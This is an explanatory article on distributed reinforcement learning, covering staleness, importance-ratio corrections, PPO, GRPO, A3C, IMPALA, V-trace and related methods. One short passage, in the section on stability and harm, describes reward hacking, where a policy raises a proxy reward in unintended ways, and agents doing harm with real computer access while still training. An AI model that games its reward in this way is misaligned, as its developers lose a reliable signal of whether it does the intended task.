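# Distributed reinforcement learning: stale data, changing policies and the safety of parallel learners

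## How distributed reinforcement learning works

Distributed reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error on many processors at once. Some processors run the agent and record what it does, while others use the records to improve it. Researchers developed the approach on video games in the 2010s, and AI companies now apply it to language models, which practise on mathematics problems, programming tasks and work with software tools. Running the agent and improving it rarely take the same amount of time, so a system that keeps both groups of processors busy trains the agent on the behaviour of earlier versions of itself. Much of the research in the field concerns how old that behaviour can get before it harms training.

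### Policy, reward and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever chooses the actions. In the usual account, given in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Samsami and Alimadad, 2020), the agent receives a state at each step, picks an action, gets a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy.

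In an Atari game, the state is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in score. For a language model, the state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The reward usually comes once, at the end. For a maths problem, it might be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

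Training tries to raise J(θ), the average total reward of the policy. Policy gradient methods do so by estimating which small change to the weights would raise J fastest, making that change, and repeating. The formula for the direction is

∇J(θ) = E_π [ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E_π means the average over rollouts from π. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights so that the action becomes more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. If the policy can expect 6 points from some position, an action that leads to 8 has an advantage of +2, and one that leads to 5 has an advantage of −1. Multiplying the two terms makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, in proportion. Raw reward would also work in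 place of the advantage, but as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, subtracting an average that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient the same and makes the estimate much less noisy.

The π under the E causes most of the trouble in distributed training, and it comes from the way the gradient is derived. J is a sum over every possible rollout of its probability p times its reward R. Changing the weights θ changes the probability of a given rollout but not its reward, so the gradient of J is the sum of ∇p times R. That sum has far too many terms to compute directly, but the identity ∇p = p ∇ log p turns it into a sum of p times (R ∇ log p). This is the average of R ∇ log p over rollouts, weighted by their probability, and it can be estimated by running the policy many times. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on θ, so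 they drop out of ∇ log p, which leaves only the gradients of the actions' log-probabilities.

The p in that average is the probability under the current weights. If the rollouts come from another policy, they appear in the wrong proportions, and their average is no longer the gradient of J. Training is on-policy if the rollouts come from the current policy and off-policy otherwise. Strictly, even one update to the weights makes all existing data off-policy.

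### Actors, learners and the cost of waiting

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) divided training between processes called actors and a learner, a design that later systems widely adopted. Each actor copies the newest weights and runs that copy in its environment for a fixed number of steps. It records each state, action and reward, along with the probabilities its copy gave to the actions. It puts this record, called a rollout, in a queue, then fetches the newest weights and starts again. The learner takes batches of rollouts from the queue and uses them to update the weights. By then, it may have made several updates since the actor took its copy. The actor's copy is called the behaviour policy, μ, and the version being trained is the learner policy, π. Staleness, or policy lag, is the number of updates between them.

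The obvious remedy for stale data is synchronous training, in which all the actors finish, the learner updates, and the actors start again from the same new weights. The slowest actor then limits the speed of the whole system. Espeholt and colleagues measured this on a simulated 3D puzzle whose episodes vary in length and take a long time to restart. With 48 processor cores, a synchronous system whose copies of the game waited for each other after every step processed about 5,000 frames a second. IMPALA, which does not wait, processed 20,500 on the same number of cores. Waiting less often closed most of the gap, as a synchronous version that paused only at the end of each recorded stretch reached 17,500.

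Language models make the waiting worse because their answers vary so much in length. Lambert says reasoning models produce 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and notes that one very long answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. Generating and scoring answers often take up most of the running time, according to *GAC* (2026). Even so, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale reinforcement learning on language models as still synchronous. A growing number of systems instead use asynchronous training, in which the actors and the learner each run at their own pace.

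Suppose an answer takes ten minutes to generate and an update takes one. The learner makes ten updates while the actor generates the answer, so it is about ten updates old when finished. If it then waits in the queue for three minutes, it is about thirteen updates old when the learner uses it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits this lag into the part that builds up during generation and the part that builds up while a finished answer waits. A shorter queue reduces only the waiting part, so the generation part needs a different remedy.

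Some systems let the actor pick up new weights in the middle of an answer. In the example, when the answer is finished, the tokens from the first minute would be ten updates old and those from the last minute only one. *KnitTrans* (2026) notes that the age of an answer usually means the age of its oldest token, which gives ten. Li and colleagues take the mean over all tokens, which gives five and a half. Published staleness figures are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows which convention each one uses. A batch can also contain answers of different ages. He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, give the example of a learner at version 8 that trains on answers from versions 5 and 7, with lags of three and one.

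How much does the lag cost? Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with openly available weights, on mathematics problems and varied the maximum age of the answers they let in. Older answers slowed the early part of training, and a limit of eight updates slowed it most. Per hour the comparison can come out the other way, because the asynchronous system takes more steps. With a filter of their own design that discards some of the surplus answers, the same team report matching synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. (GPUs are the chips that do the computing.)

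However, discarding answers based on age alone can skew the training data towards easy problems, because hard problems tend to need long answers, and long answers are old by the time they are finished. Age in updates is also a crude measure of how much the policy has changed, since one large update may change it more than ten tiny ones.

### Stale gradients and stale experience

In a distributed system, either the gradients or the data can be stale, meaning out of date. A3C, an algorithm from 2016, has stale gradients. Each worker copies a shared set of weights, plays for a while, computes a gradient from its own play and sends that gradient to the shared network. The worker's data matches its copy of the weights, so the gradient is a fair estimate for that copy. But other workers have changed the shared weights in the meantime. For example, suppose a policy has a single weight that earns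 the most reward at 5. A worker copies the weight at 3 and correctly computes that it should increase. Before its gradient arrives, other workers push the shared weight to 6. The stale gradient then pushes the weight even higher, away from the best value.

In IMPALA, the actors send the learner experience instead of gradients. The learner computes every gradient on its current weights, so no gradient is late, but the experience is stale because it comes from an older policy.

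A record of experience contains each action and the probability it had at the time, so the learner can compare that probability with the current one and correct for the change. A gradient is a sum over many actions, and once a worker has added them up, the receiver can't reweight them individually. The receiver can apply a late gradient, shrink it or discard it. Samsami and Alimadad report that the central server in Gorila, a distributed system from 2015, discarded outdated gradients.

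Papers use different terms for stale experience. *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (2024), a survey, uses "stale update" for an update made with data from an obsolete model, while *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (2020) refers to a "stale policy issue". Old experience is not a defect in every algorithm. Gorila learned estimates of how valuable each action is, rather than a policy gradient, and stored old experience for reuse by design.

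### The importance ratio

The standard correction for stale experience is to count each recorded action more or less heavily according to how its probability has changed. The weight is the importance ratio,

ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

that is, the probability of the action under the learner policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

Suppose a policy has two actions: left, which always earns 1 point, and right, which always earns 3. The behaviour policy chose left 80% of the time and right 20%. After some updates, the learner policy chooses each half the time, so its true average reward is 2. Ten old rollouts would typically contain eight lefts and two rights, for an average of 1.4, which is the behaviour policy's average reward. The ratios correct for this by giving each left a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, because left has become less common, and each right a weight of 0.5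 / 0.2 = 2.5, because right has become more common. The eight lefts then contribute 8 × 0.625 × 1 = 5 and the two rights contribute 2 × 2.5 × 3 = 15. Dividing the total of 20 by ten rollouts gives 2, the learner policy's true average reward, even though that policy produced none of the data.

The corrected estimate is noisy. If the ten old rollouts had happened to contain three rights instead of two, it would have jumped from 2 to about 2.69. In ten fresh rollouts from the learner policy, one extra right would move the average by only 0.2. The corrected estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on a few rare events, and more so as the two policies drift apart. The correction also fails if the behaviour policy gave zero probability to an action the learner policy now takes, since that action never appears in the data.

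Long answers are harder to correct for because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000. Many methods therefore apply a separate ratio to each token, which keeps the numbers manageable. However, a token's own ratio corrects only for the choice of that token and ignores the change in how often the policy would have reached that point in the text.

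One can also limit the ratios, either by truncation, which caps extreme ratios, or by masking, which drops the data that has them. With a cap of 2 in the example, each right counts for 2 instead of 2.5. The estimate falls from the correct 2 to 1.7, but one extra right moves it by 0.54 instead of 0.69. The same trade-off appears in a bound on training progress that He and colleagues proved, which gets worse with the typical squared size of the estimated gradient and with its bias (systematic error). Capping controls the size but adds bias, and the staler the data, the more ratios hit the cap. V-trace, the correction that Espeholt and colleagues built into IMPALA, also caps its ratios.

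### Clipping in PPO and the group advantage in GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, uses the ratio in a different way. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data instead of one, which makes the data slightly stale after the first step. They warned that doing this with the plain policy gradient is "not well-justified" and often produces destructively large updates. PPO maximises this quantity instead:

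L(θ) = E_μ [ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.2, if an action has a positive advantage and is already more than 20% likelier than it was, the objective is flat and the action contributes no gradient. The same happens if an action has a negative advantage and its ratio is already below 0.8. In all other cases, the update proceeds as usual. Clipping thus stops the learner from using one batch to push an action's probability further once it has already moved far enough in that direction.

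Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Using the importance ratio without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task. So reweighting alone was not enough, even on data that was only a few steps old.

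Data from an asynchronous system can be much older than that, and clipping then has some odd effects. In ordinary PPO every ratio starts at 1, because the learner begins with the policy that collected the batch. With stale data, the ratios already differ from 1 at the start. In the earlier example, the ratios are 0.625 for left and 2.5 for right. The learner policy averages 2 points, so left has an advantage of −1 and right an advantage of +1. Both ratios are already past the clipping limit in the desired direction, so the batch contributes nothing to the update. If the rewards are swapped, so that left earns 3 and right earns 1, neither ratio is clipped. The update then lowers the probability of right with the full weight of 2.5, and that weight has no upper limit. He and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover the standard form of GRPO because it lacks this limit for negative advantages.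 A later variant, decoupled PPO, allows the clipping range to be centered on a different policy from the one that generated the data.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, keeps PPO's clipping and changes how one gets the advantage. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the reward from each state. For a language model that is a large extra expense, and GRPO does without it. The system samples a group of n answers to the same question, scores them with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and gives answer i the advantage

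Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ) ) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four get the same reward there is nothing to compare, and the group teaches the model nothing. Every token in an answer shares the answer's advantage. As *DAPO* (2025) sets out the full objective, each token also has its own importance ratio and its own clip, and a separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

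Under GRPO, staleness affects the advantage as well as the ratio. The group's average reflects the policy that generated the answers, so an answer that scored above its group's average ten updates ago may be mediocre for the current policy.

### Why the data keeps changing

Most machine learning trains on a fixed set of examples, but reinforcement learning is non-stationary, which means that the data or the environment changes during training. The learner itself causes some of this change. For example, an agent that has just learned to leave the first room of a maze starts to see the second, where its old experience is of little use.

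Other learners can also make an agent's environment change. Samsami and Alimadad mention systems in which several agents share an environment and each tries to maximise its own return. Each agent's environment includes the others, which keep adapting. An agent that learns to play paper against an opponent who favours rock will start losing if it keeps playing paper after the opponent learns to play scissors. This differs from running many actors in A3C or IMPALA, where each actor has its own copy of the environment and all of them help train a single policy.

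Finally, people can change the task or the reward, for instance by releasing a new version of a game mid-run or adding a penalty for long-winded answers.

The importance ratio corrects only for changes in the learner's own policy. It compares the probabilities that the agent's old and new policies give to an action, but doesn't account for changes in what that action leads to. If the developers have changed only the scoring, they can rescore the stored rollouts. If an opponent has changed, the recorded outcome may no longer be possible, and reweighting the agent's own actions can't correct for that.

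### Stability, behaviour and harm

Most of the technical literature is about whether training stays stable, which researchers usually judge from a curve of reward over time. The worst outcome is collapse, an abrupt and severe fall in reward from which the run does not recover. He et al. mention it as a risk of setting the limit on importance ratios too loosely.

A trained policy can behave badly even if its training curve is smooth, because the curve shows only the reward that the designers measured. Lambert calls the reward in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective". A policy can raise this reward in ways nobody intended, which is known as reward hacking, and a stable run will then reinforce the unintended behavior. Checking for this requires separate tests on the finished model, with measures other than the training reward.

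Agents may also do harm while they are still learning. In an Atari game they can do little, though a run that collapses wastes money and electricity. An agent with access to real computers can do more, because its actions take effect when the actor carries them out, before the learner has used the rollout. Staleness can prolong this risk, apart from any effect it has on the gradient. If the learner trains away a dangerous habit, an actor in the ten-minute example that keeps its old weights until the answer is finished can go on acting on the habit for up to ten minutes.

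## Old gradients in A3C and old experience in IMPALA

A3C and IMPALA date from 2016 and 2018, when researchers tested distributed reinforcement learning mostly on video games. A3C applies stale gradients without correcting them, while IMPALA corrects for stale experience, so the effects of staleness are easier to see in A3C.

### How A3C works

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) addresses a different problem, unstable training. Training is unstable because consecutive game frames are nearly identical, which makes successive updates similar, and because the frames an agent sees change as it improves. DQN, an earlier Atari agent, stored its experience and trained on random samples of it. This technique, experience replay, takes extra memory and computation, and it works only with algorithms that can learn from an older policy's data. Mnih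 and colleagues instead ran many copies of the game at once. One copy might be at the start of a game while another is close to the end, so the updates cover a variety of situations without stored experience.

A3C stands for Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic. "Actor" in this name means the policy, and "critic" means V(s), an estimate of the total reward still to come from state s. One neural network usually produces both. In the Atari experiments, 16 workers ran on the processor cores of a single machine, each with its own copy of the game, and each repeated the same loop:

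1. The worker copies the shared weights.
2. It plays five actions with that copy, or fewer if the game ends.
3. It works backwards from the state where it stopped to estimate the return R that followed each action. R starts at V of the last state, or at 0 if the game is over. At each earlier step, R becomes r + γR, where r is the reward at that step and γ is 0.99, so later rewards count for slightly less.
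4. For each action, it computes ∇ log π(a | s) (R − V(s)), which is the policy gradient with R − V(s) as the advantage. It also computes a gradient that moves V(s) closer to R.
5. It adds up these gradients, applies the sum to the shared weights and starts again.

Suppose the worker earns 1, 0 and 2 points from three actions, and V predicts 10 more points from the state where it stops. Ignoring the small discount, R is 12 for the last action, 12 for the middle one and 13 for the first. If V predicted 11 points from the first state, the first action has an advantage of +2, so the update makes it more likely. The objective also includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random so that it does not settle on one action too early.

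Following an earlier method called Hogwild!, Mnih and colleagues let the workers apply their gradients without locks. Parallel programs normally make each thread lock a shared number before changing it, so that no other thread can change it at the same time. Without locks, two workers can read the same weight, say 5.0, at the same moment. If one adds 0.2 and the other adds 0.3, the weight ends up at 5.2 or 5.3, depending on which worker writes last, instead of 5.5. The system occasionally loses an update, but no worker has to wait for another. Adding up the gradients over several actions before applying them makes such clashes rarer.

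The workers also share part of the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. A3C uses RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Mnih and colleagues compared three optimisers on four games, with 50 random learning rates and starting weights for each. RMSProp with a running average shared by all workers was the most reliable, followed by RMSProp with a separate average for each worker, and then by momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

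The loop does not account for the age of a gradient. If all 16 workers run at the same speed, then after a worker copies the weights, each of the other 15 makes one update before that worker applies its gradient. A typical gradient is therefore about 15 updates old.

### What A3C achieved

Mnih and colleagues trained A3C on 57 Atari games and scaled the scores so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. After four days on 16 processor cores, the best version averaged 623%. The strongest earlier agent in their comparison, a refinement of DQN, averaged 464% after eight days on a GPU. Gorila, which trained on 100 machines for four days, averaged 215%.

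A3C's best version had a median score of 113%, below the refined DQN's 128%, so very high scores on a few games account for much of its lead in the mean. On some games A3C learned almost nothing. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it scored 0.1 after four days, while the original DQN scored 25.8.

The learning curves were nonetheless stable. On five games, each tested with 50 learning rates and random starting weights, almost no run scored zero within the range of learning rates that worked. Mnih and colleagues concluded that their methods "do not collapse or diverge once they are learning". Freeway shows that an agent can train without collapsing and still fail at the task.

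With 16 workers, A3C reached a fixed score 12.5 times faster than with one, averaged over seven games. Stale gradients may account for some of the shortfall from a 16-fold speedup, but the experiment does not separate their effect from other overheads. One-step Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, became 24 times faster with 16 workers because it also needed less data as the number of workers grew.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still gives the original explanation that parallel workers help because they see unrelated states, which decorrelates the data and makes it more stationary. The evidence is indirect. Three of the four algorithms that Mnih and colleagues tested learn action values, as DQN does, and all three trained successfully without experience replay.

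Even if the explanation is right, it supports running workers in parallel, not running them asynchronously. A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, keeps the many copies of the game but makes the workers wait for each other, so it has no stale gradients. Espeholt and colleagues compared A3C with a batched form of A2C and with IMPALA on five tasks in a simulated 3D world. Either A2C or IMPALA had the best final score on every task, and on four of the five they were ahead of A3C throughout training. Varied data probably helped all three systems, and stale gradients probably did not help A3C.

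### How much delay a learner can tolerate

The damage from a late gradient depends on the step size, and a simple example shows exactly how. Suppose training has to minimise f(x) = ½λx², where x is a single weight. The best value of x is 0 and the gradient is λx. The number λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as x moves. Each update subtracts the gradient times a step size η. If every gradient arrives τ updates late, then

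xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλ xₜ₋τ

With ηλ = 1 and no delay, x goes from 1 to 0 in one step and stays there. With a delay of one update, and x at 1 for the first two steps, the sequence runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. When x reaches 0, the next gradient applied was computed at x = 1, so it pushes x on to −1. With ηλ = 1.5, the swings grow. From the same start, x goes to −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6. Without delay, this step size would halve the distance to 0 at every update.

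Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the general limit. The weight settles at 0 only if

ηλ < 2 sin( π / (2(2τ + 1)) )

To see where this comes from, look for solutions in which x is multiplied by the same number z at every update. Putting xₜ = zᵗ into the update rule gives

zᵗᵃᵘ⁺¹ − zᵗᵃᵘ + ηλ = 0, where "tau" in the exponent stands for τ.

If z is complex, x swings back and forth. The swings die out if the size of z is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At the limit the size is exactly 1, so multiplying by z is a rotation by some angle φ. The equation then becomes ηλ = z^τ(1 − z). Since ηλ is a positive real number, the angles of z^τ and 1 − z must cancel, and the smallest φ at which they do is π/(2τ + 1). The size of 1 − z is 2 sin(φ/2), which gives the formula. One full swing takes 2π/φ = 4τ + 2 updates, which is six for τ = 1, as in the example above.

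The limit on ηλ is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one update and about 0.18 with a delay of eight. At the 15 updates estimated for A3C, it would be about 0.10. For long delays τ, it is close to π/(2τ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe step size. In a network with many weights, the direction with the greatest curvature limits the step size for all of them, which slows progress in the flatter directions. Researchers have since looked for a similar relation between delay and step size in language models.

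Giladi and colleagues tested the relation by training an image classifier without delay until it had settled, then adding a delay and continuing at various learning rates. The highest learning rate at which the network remained settled fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. They also found that ordinary momentum makes delayed training less stable. This fits the finding that momentum performed poorly in A3C, although Mnih and colleagues did not test whether delay was the cause.

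Delay amplifies noise even when it is below the limit. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) models training as a continuous process with delay τ and an effective curvature v, and finds that training diverges if vτ exceeds π/2. For long delays, this agrees with the formula above. Below that point, the weight keeps jittering around its best value, and delay multiplies the variance of the jitter by (1 + sin vτ)/cos vτ. At vτ = 1, well within the stable range, the variance is about 3.4 times its value without delay.

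*A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that, for quadratics with noise-free gradients, delayed gradient descent does no better than taking one step, waiting τ rounds for the next gradient, and then taking another. Parallel workers are useful when gradients are noisy, because many workers together give a better estimate than one. Policy gradients are very noisy, so A3C is a favourable case for parallel workers.

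A3C probably needed no correction for stale gradients because its learning rate was already suited to them. Mnih and colleagues chose the rate by testing values with the asynchronous workers running, so a value too large for the delay would have scored badly. All the workers also ran on one machine, which kept the delay short and fairly regular.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

In the quadratic example, a late gradient is computed from the correct function but at an outdated point. The function never changes, and overshooting produces a larger gradient in the opposite direction. In reinforcement learning, the weights also determine which data the agent collects, and overshooting can weaken the correction.

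Suppose an agent has a good action and a bad one, and the good one earns 1 point more. The policy has a single weight θ and picks the good action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the usual choice for two actions. The policy gradient with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5. If a few late gradients push p down to 0.01, the gradient falls to 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The agent now tries the good action only once in 100 attempts, so it has little chance of learning that this action is better. An entropy bonus counteracts this, but a large one keeps the agent from fully committing to good actions.

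The curvature also changes during training, so a step size that is safe early can become unsafe later. In A3C, the worker computes both its policy and its value estimate V from the same old copy of the weights, so the advantages in a late gradient are also out of date.

### From gradients to rollouts

IMPALA's actors send rollouts instead of gradients, so the learner can process a whole batch in parallel on a GPU, whereas each A3C worker handles only a few steps at a time. In the largest configuration Espeholt and colleagues tested, IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second with 500 CPU cores and one GPU. A3C processed 46,000 to 50,000 on 200 cores, depending on the task. IMPALA was therefore about twice as fast per core, though it also used a GPU.

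For large networks, IMPALA can use several learners that wait for each other at every update, so only the collection of experience is asynchronous. On a set of 30 tasks, using eight learners raised the speed from 30,000 to 210,000 frames a second with almost no change in the final score.

An earlier system, GA3C, also separated acting from learning in this way, but Espeholt and colleagues report that the lag made its training unstable. Its developers added a tiny constant to the action probabilities, which only partly helped. IMPALA uses V-trace to correct for the lag.

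### V-trace

The learner needs to know V(s), the reward it can expect from state s under its own policy π. The rollouts show only what happened under the older policy μ. V-trace computes a corrected target v for each state in a rollout and trains V to match it. For the state at step k of a rollout that continues for n steps, the target is

vₖ = V(sₖ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ (cₖ ⋯ cₜ₋₁) ρₜ δₜ, for t from k to k + n − 1

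where

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

is the prediction error at step t: how much better things turned out over one step than V had predicted. Both ρₜ and cₜ are the importance ratio at step t with a cap on it. The cap is ρ̄ for ρₜ and c̄ for cₜ, and ρ̄ must be at least as large as c̄. For t = k there are no c's to multiply, and their product counts as 1.

Suppose V predicts 5 points from the first state, the prediction errors at the next two steps are +1 and +2, and the importance ratios are 0.5 and 3. Both caps are 1, and γ is 1. The first error adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the target. The second adds 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, because the ratio of 3 is capped at 1 and the first step's c of 0.5 halves the result. The target is therefore 6.5. It would be 8 without correction and 8.5 with uncapped ratios. If the data come from the current policy, every ratio is 1 and V-trace gives the same target as the n-step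 method in A3C.

The two caps have different effects. The cap c̄ limits how much prediction errors later in a rollout change the value estimates of earlier states. The c's are multiplied together, so without a cap their product can become extremely large, as can the ratio for a language model's whole answer. With c̄ = 1 the product can never exceed 1, and it shrinks wherever the learner policy has become less likely to take the recorded actions, which reduces the influence of later errors. The choice of c̄ affects how fast V converges but not the values it converges to. Once V reaches those values, the average prediction error weighted by ρ is zero in every state, and multiplying it by different c's leaves it at zero.

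The cap ρ̄ determines which policy's values V converges to, because it changes the weighting of the errors. Espeholt and colleagues proved that this policy lies between μ and π and gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of ρ̄μ(a | s) and π(a | s).

For example, suppose the learner policy chooses between two actions with probabilities π = (0.9, 0.1), and the behaviour policy used μ = (0.3, 0.7). With ρ̄ = 1, the smaller of ρ̄μ and π is 0.3 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. Dividing both by their sum gives (0.75, 0.25). If the first action earns 1 point and the second earns nothing, the learner policy is worth 0.9 points and the behaviour policy 0.3, but V settles at 0.75. Raising the cap to 2 raises V to about 0.86. At 3, the largest ratio in the example, the error disappears. As the cap approaches 0, V approaches 0.3, the value of the behaviour policy.

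The learner updates the policy in the direction

ρₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ( rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ) )

so the bias affects the policy as well as V. As with separate ratios for each token, the states still appear as often as they did under μ. The proof also has a narrow scope. It covers a V that can store a separate number for every state and that training visits in every state infinitely often, which is not how a neural network learns. In practice the bias seems to have been worth accepting. Espeholt and colleagues tried ρ̄ at 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best.

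### With and without correction

Espeholt and colleagues trained IMPALA on five tasks with different versions of the correction to see whether it matters. "One-step ratio" uses the importance ratio for the policy update but leaves the targets for V uncorrected. They repeated the tests with half of every batch drawn at random from stored experience, which makes the data considerably older. The table gives average final scores for the three best of 24 settings.

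| Task | No correction | One-step ratio | V-trace | No correction, replay | One-step ratio, replay | V-trace, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 47.1 |
| Keys-and-doors puzzle | 29.1 | 35.9 | 32.9 | 21.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 | 25.4 | 31.3 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 34.5 |
| Finding goals in a maze | 94.9 | 215.8 | 229.2 | 85.0 | 204.8 | 250.8 |
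| Collecting fruit | 16.1 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 46.9 |

Espeholt and colleagues describe the lag without replay as negligible, but leaving out the correction cut the laser-tag score from 31.3 to 5.0. Using GA3C's small constant instead made little difference, with a score of 4.3. On the water maze, leaving out the correction lowered the score by only about 14%, so the harm from a short lag can vary greatly between tasks.

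Training on older data lowered the uncorrected version's scores and raised V-trace's on every task. With fresh data, the simpler one-step ratio performed about as well as V-trace and beat it on two tasks, but with replay it did worse on four of the five. The full correction is therefore worth its complexity mainly when the data are old. These are final scores from the best settings, so they don't show whether the weak runs collapsed or never learned.

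IMPALA also did much better than A3C. Using one network for the set of 30 tasks, it scored 46.5% of human performance against A3C's 23.8%, and a version that also adjusted its own settings during training reached 49.4%. IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the level that A3C approached after seven and a half days. However, the two systems differ in hardware use and batch size as well as in staleness, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from late gradients. On the five single tasks, IMPALA's main advantage over synchronous A2C was speed, and it had the better final score on only two of them.

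### IMPACT and the choice of a reference policy

V-trace did not make asynchronous training reliable everywhere. Luo, Yao and colleagues (*IMPACT*, 2019) found IMPALA hard to tune on simulated robots because its runs were unstable. Very small learning rates stabilized training but produced low scores. Luo and colleagues suspected that the cause was IMPALA's plain policy gradient, which does not limit how far one update can move the policy.

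PPO's clipping limits how far the learner's policy moves from a reference policy. In synchronous PPO, the reference is the policy that collected the batch. In an asynchronous system, every actor may have a different policy, so each batch would keep the learner close to a different reference. Luo and colleagues therefore measured all batches against a target network, a copy of the learner policy that the system refreshes only after many updates.

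They compared three ratios, all with PPO's clipping:

- Dividing by the actor's probability trained stably but never reached good scores.
- Dividing by the target network's probability led to sudden drops in performance midway through training.
- Dividing by whichever is larger, the target's probability or half the actor's, gave the best results.

The third ratio prevents disagreement between an old actor and the target network from inflating the update. Suppose an actor took an action to which it gave a probability of 0.6, while the target network gives that action 0.02 and the learner gives it 0.1. Dividing the learner's probability by the target's gives a ratio of 5. The third ratio divides the learner's probability by 0.3 instead, which gives about 0.33.

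IMPACT also uses each batch 20 or 32 times on the robot tasks and twice on Atari games. This deliberately lets the data get older in order to learn more from each rollout. On Atari games, IMPACT reached higher scores than IMPALA with up to 30% less training time. Refreshing the target network after every one to four updates stopped the agent from learning, which supports the idea that a steady reference matters. IMPALA with clipping and reused batches but no target network did worse than synchronous PPO. The evidence is fairly limited, though, with three runs of three hours on each task.

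### Keeping every gradient fresh

A3C accepts late gradients, and IMPALA and IMPACT correct for old experience. More recent theory instead has fast workers do extra work while the weights stay fixed. *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Tyurin, Spiridonov and Rudenko, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations 2026) proposes two methods of this kind.

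In Rennala NIGT, a server sends the current weights to all workers. Each worker runs the policy, computes a gradient and immediately starts another with the same weights. Once the workers have finished a total of M gradients, they all stop, and the system averages the gradients and takes one step. Suppose M is 12 and three workers need 1, 2 and 10 minutes per gradient. After 8 minutes the first has finished eight and the second four, so the system takes its step without waiting for the third. If each worker had to deliver four gradients, the step would take 40 minutes. No gradient is stale, and a slow or disconnected worker does not delay the others, but the system throws away unfinished work at every step.

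NIGT, the update rule inside the method, keeps a running average of gradients to reduce noise. Because the average includes gradients computed at earlier weights, it brings back mild staleness. The rule compensates by computing each new gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. For example, if a weight has moved from 3 to 4 and the old average and the new gradient count equally, the method computes the new gradient at 5. If the objective is quadratic, the average of the gradients at 3 and 5 is exactly the gradient at 4. The rule also makes every step the same length, so one extreme gradient cannot move the policy far.

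Tyurin and colleagues compare their guarantee with that of AFedPG, an asynchronous method from 2025 that applies gradients as they arrive, much as A3C does. Let n equally fast workers each need time h to simulate one step, and let ε be how close to zero the gradient of J has to get. Ignoring constants, smaller factors and the time for communication, the guaranteed training times are

Rennala NIGT: h ( 1/ε² + 1/(n ε^3.5) )

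AFedPG: h ( n^(4/3)/ε^(7/3) + 1/(n ε^3.5) )

In both guarantees, the second term shrinks as workers are added. In AFedPG's, the first term grows, and at ε = 0.0001 the two terms are equal at 100 workers. Beyond roughly that number, adding workers makes the guarantee worse. AFedPG may not slow down in practice, since the true time can be well below the guarantee. In tests on simulated robots, the methods performed almost identically when all workers were equally fast. Rennala NIGT did better when speeds differed, and its lead grew when communication was also slow.

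Rennala NIGT assumes that all workers train in the same kind of environment. If one worker has an easy maze and finishes eight gradients while another has a hard maze and finishes two, a plain average gives the easy maze 80% of the weight. Malenia NIGT, the second method, averages each worker's gradients separately and then averages across workers, so both mazes count equally. It must wait for at least one gradient from every worker, so the slowest one again affects the training time.

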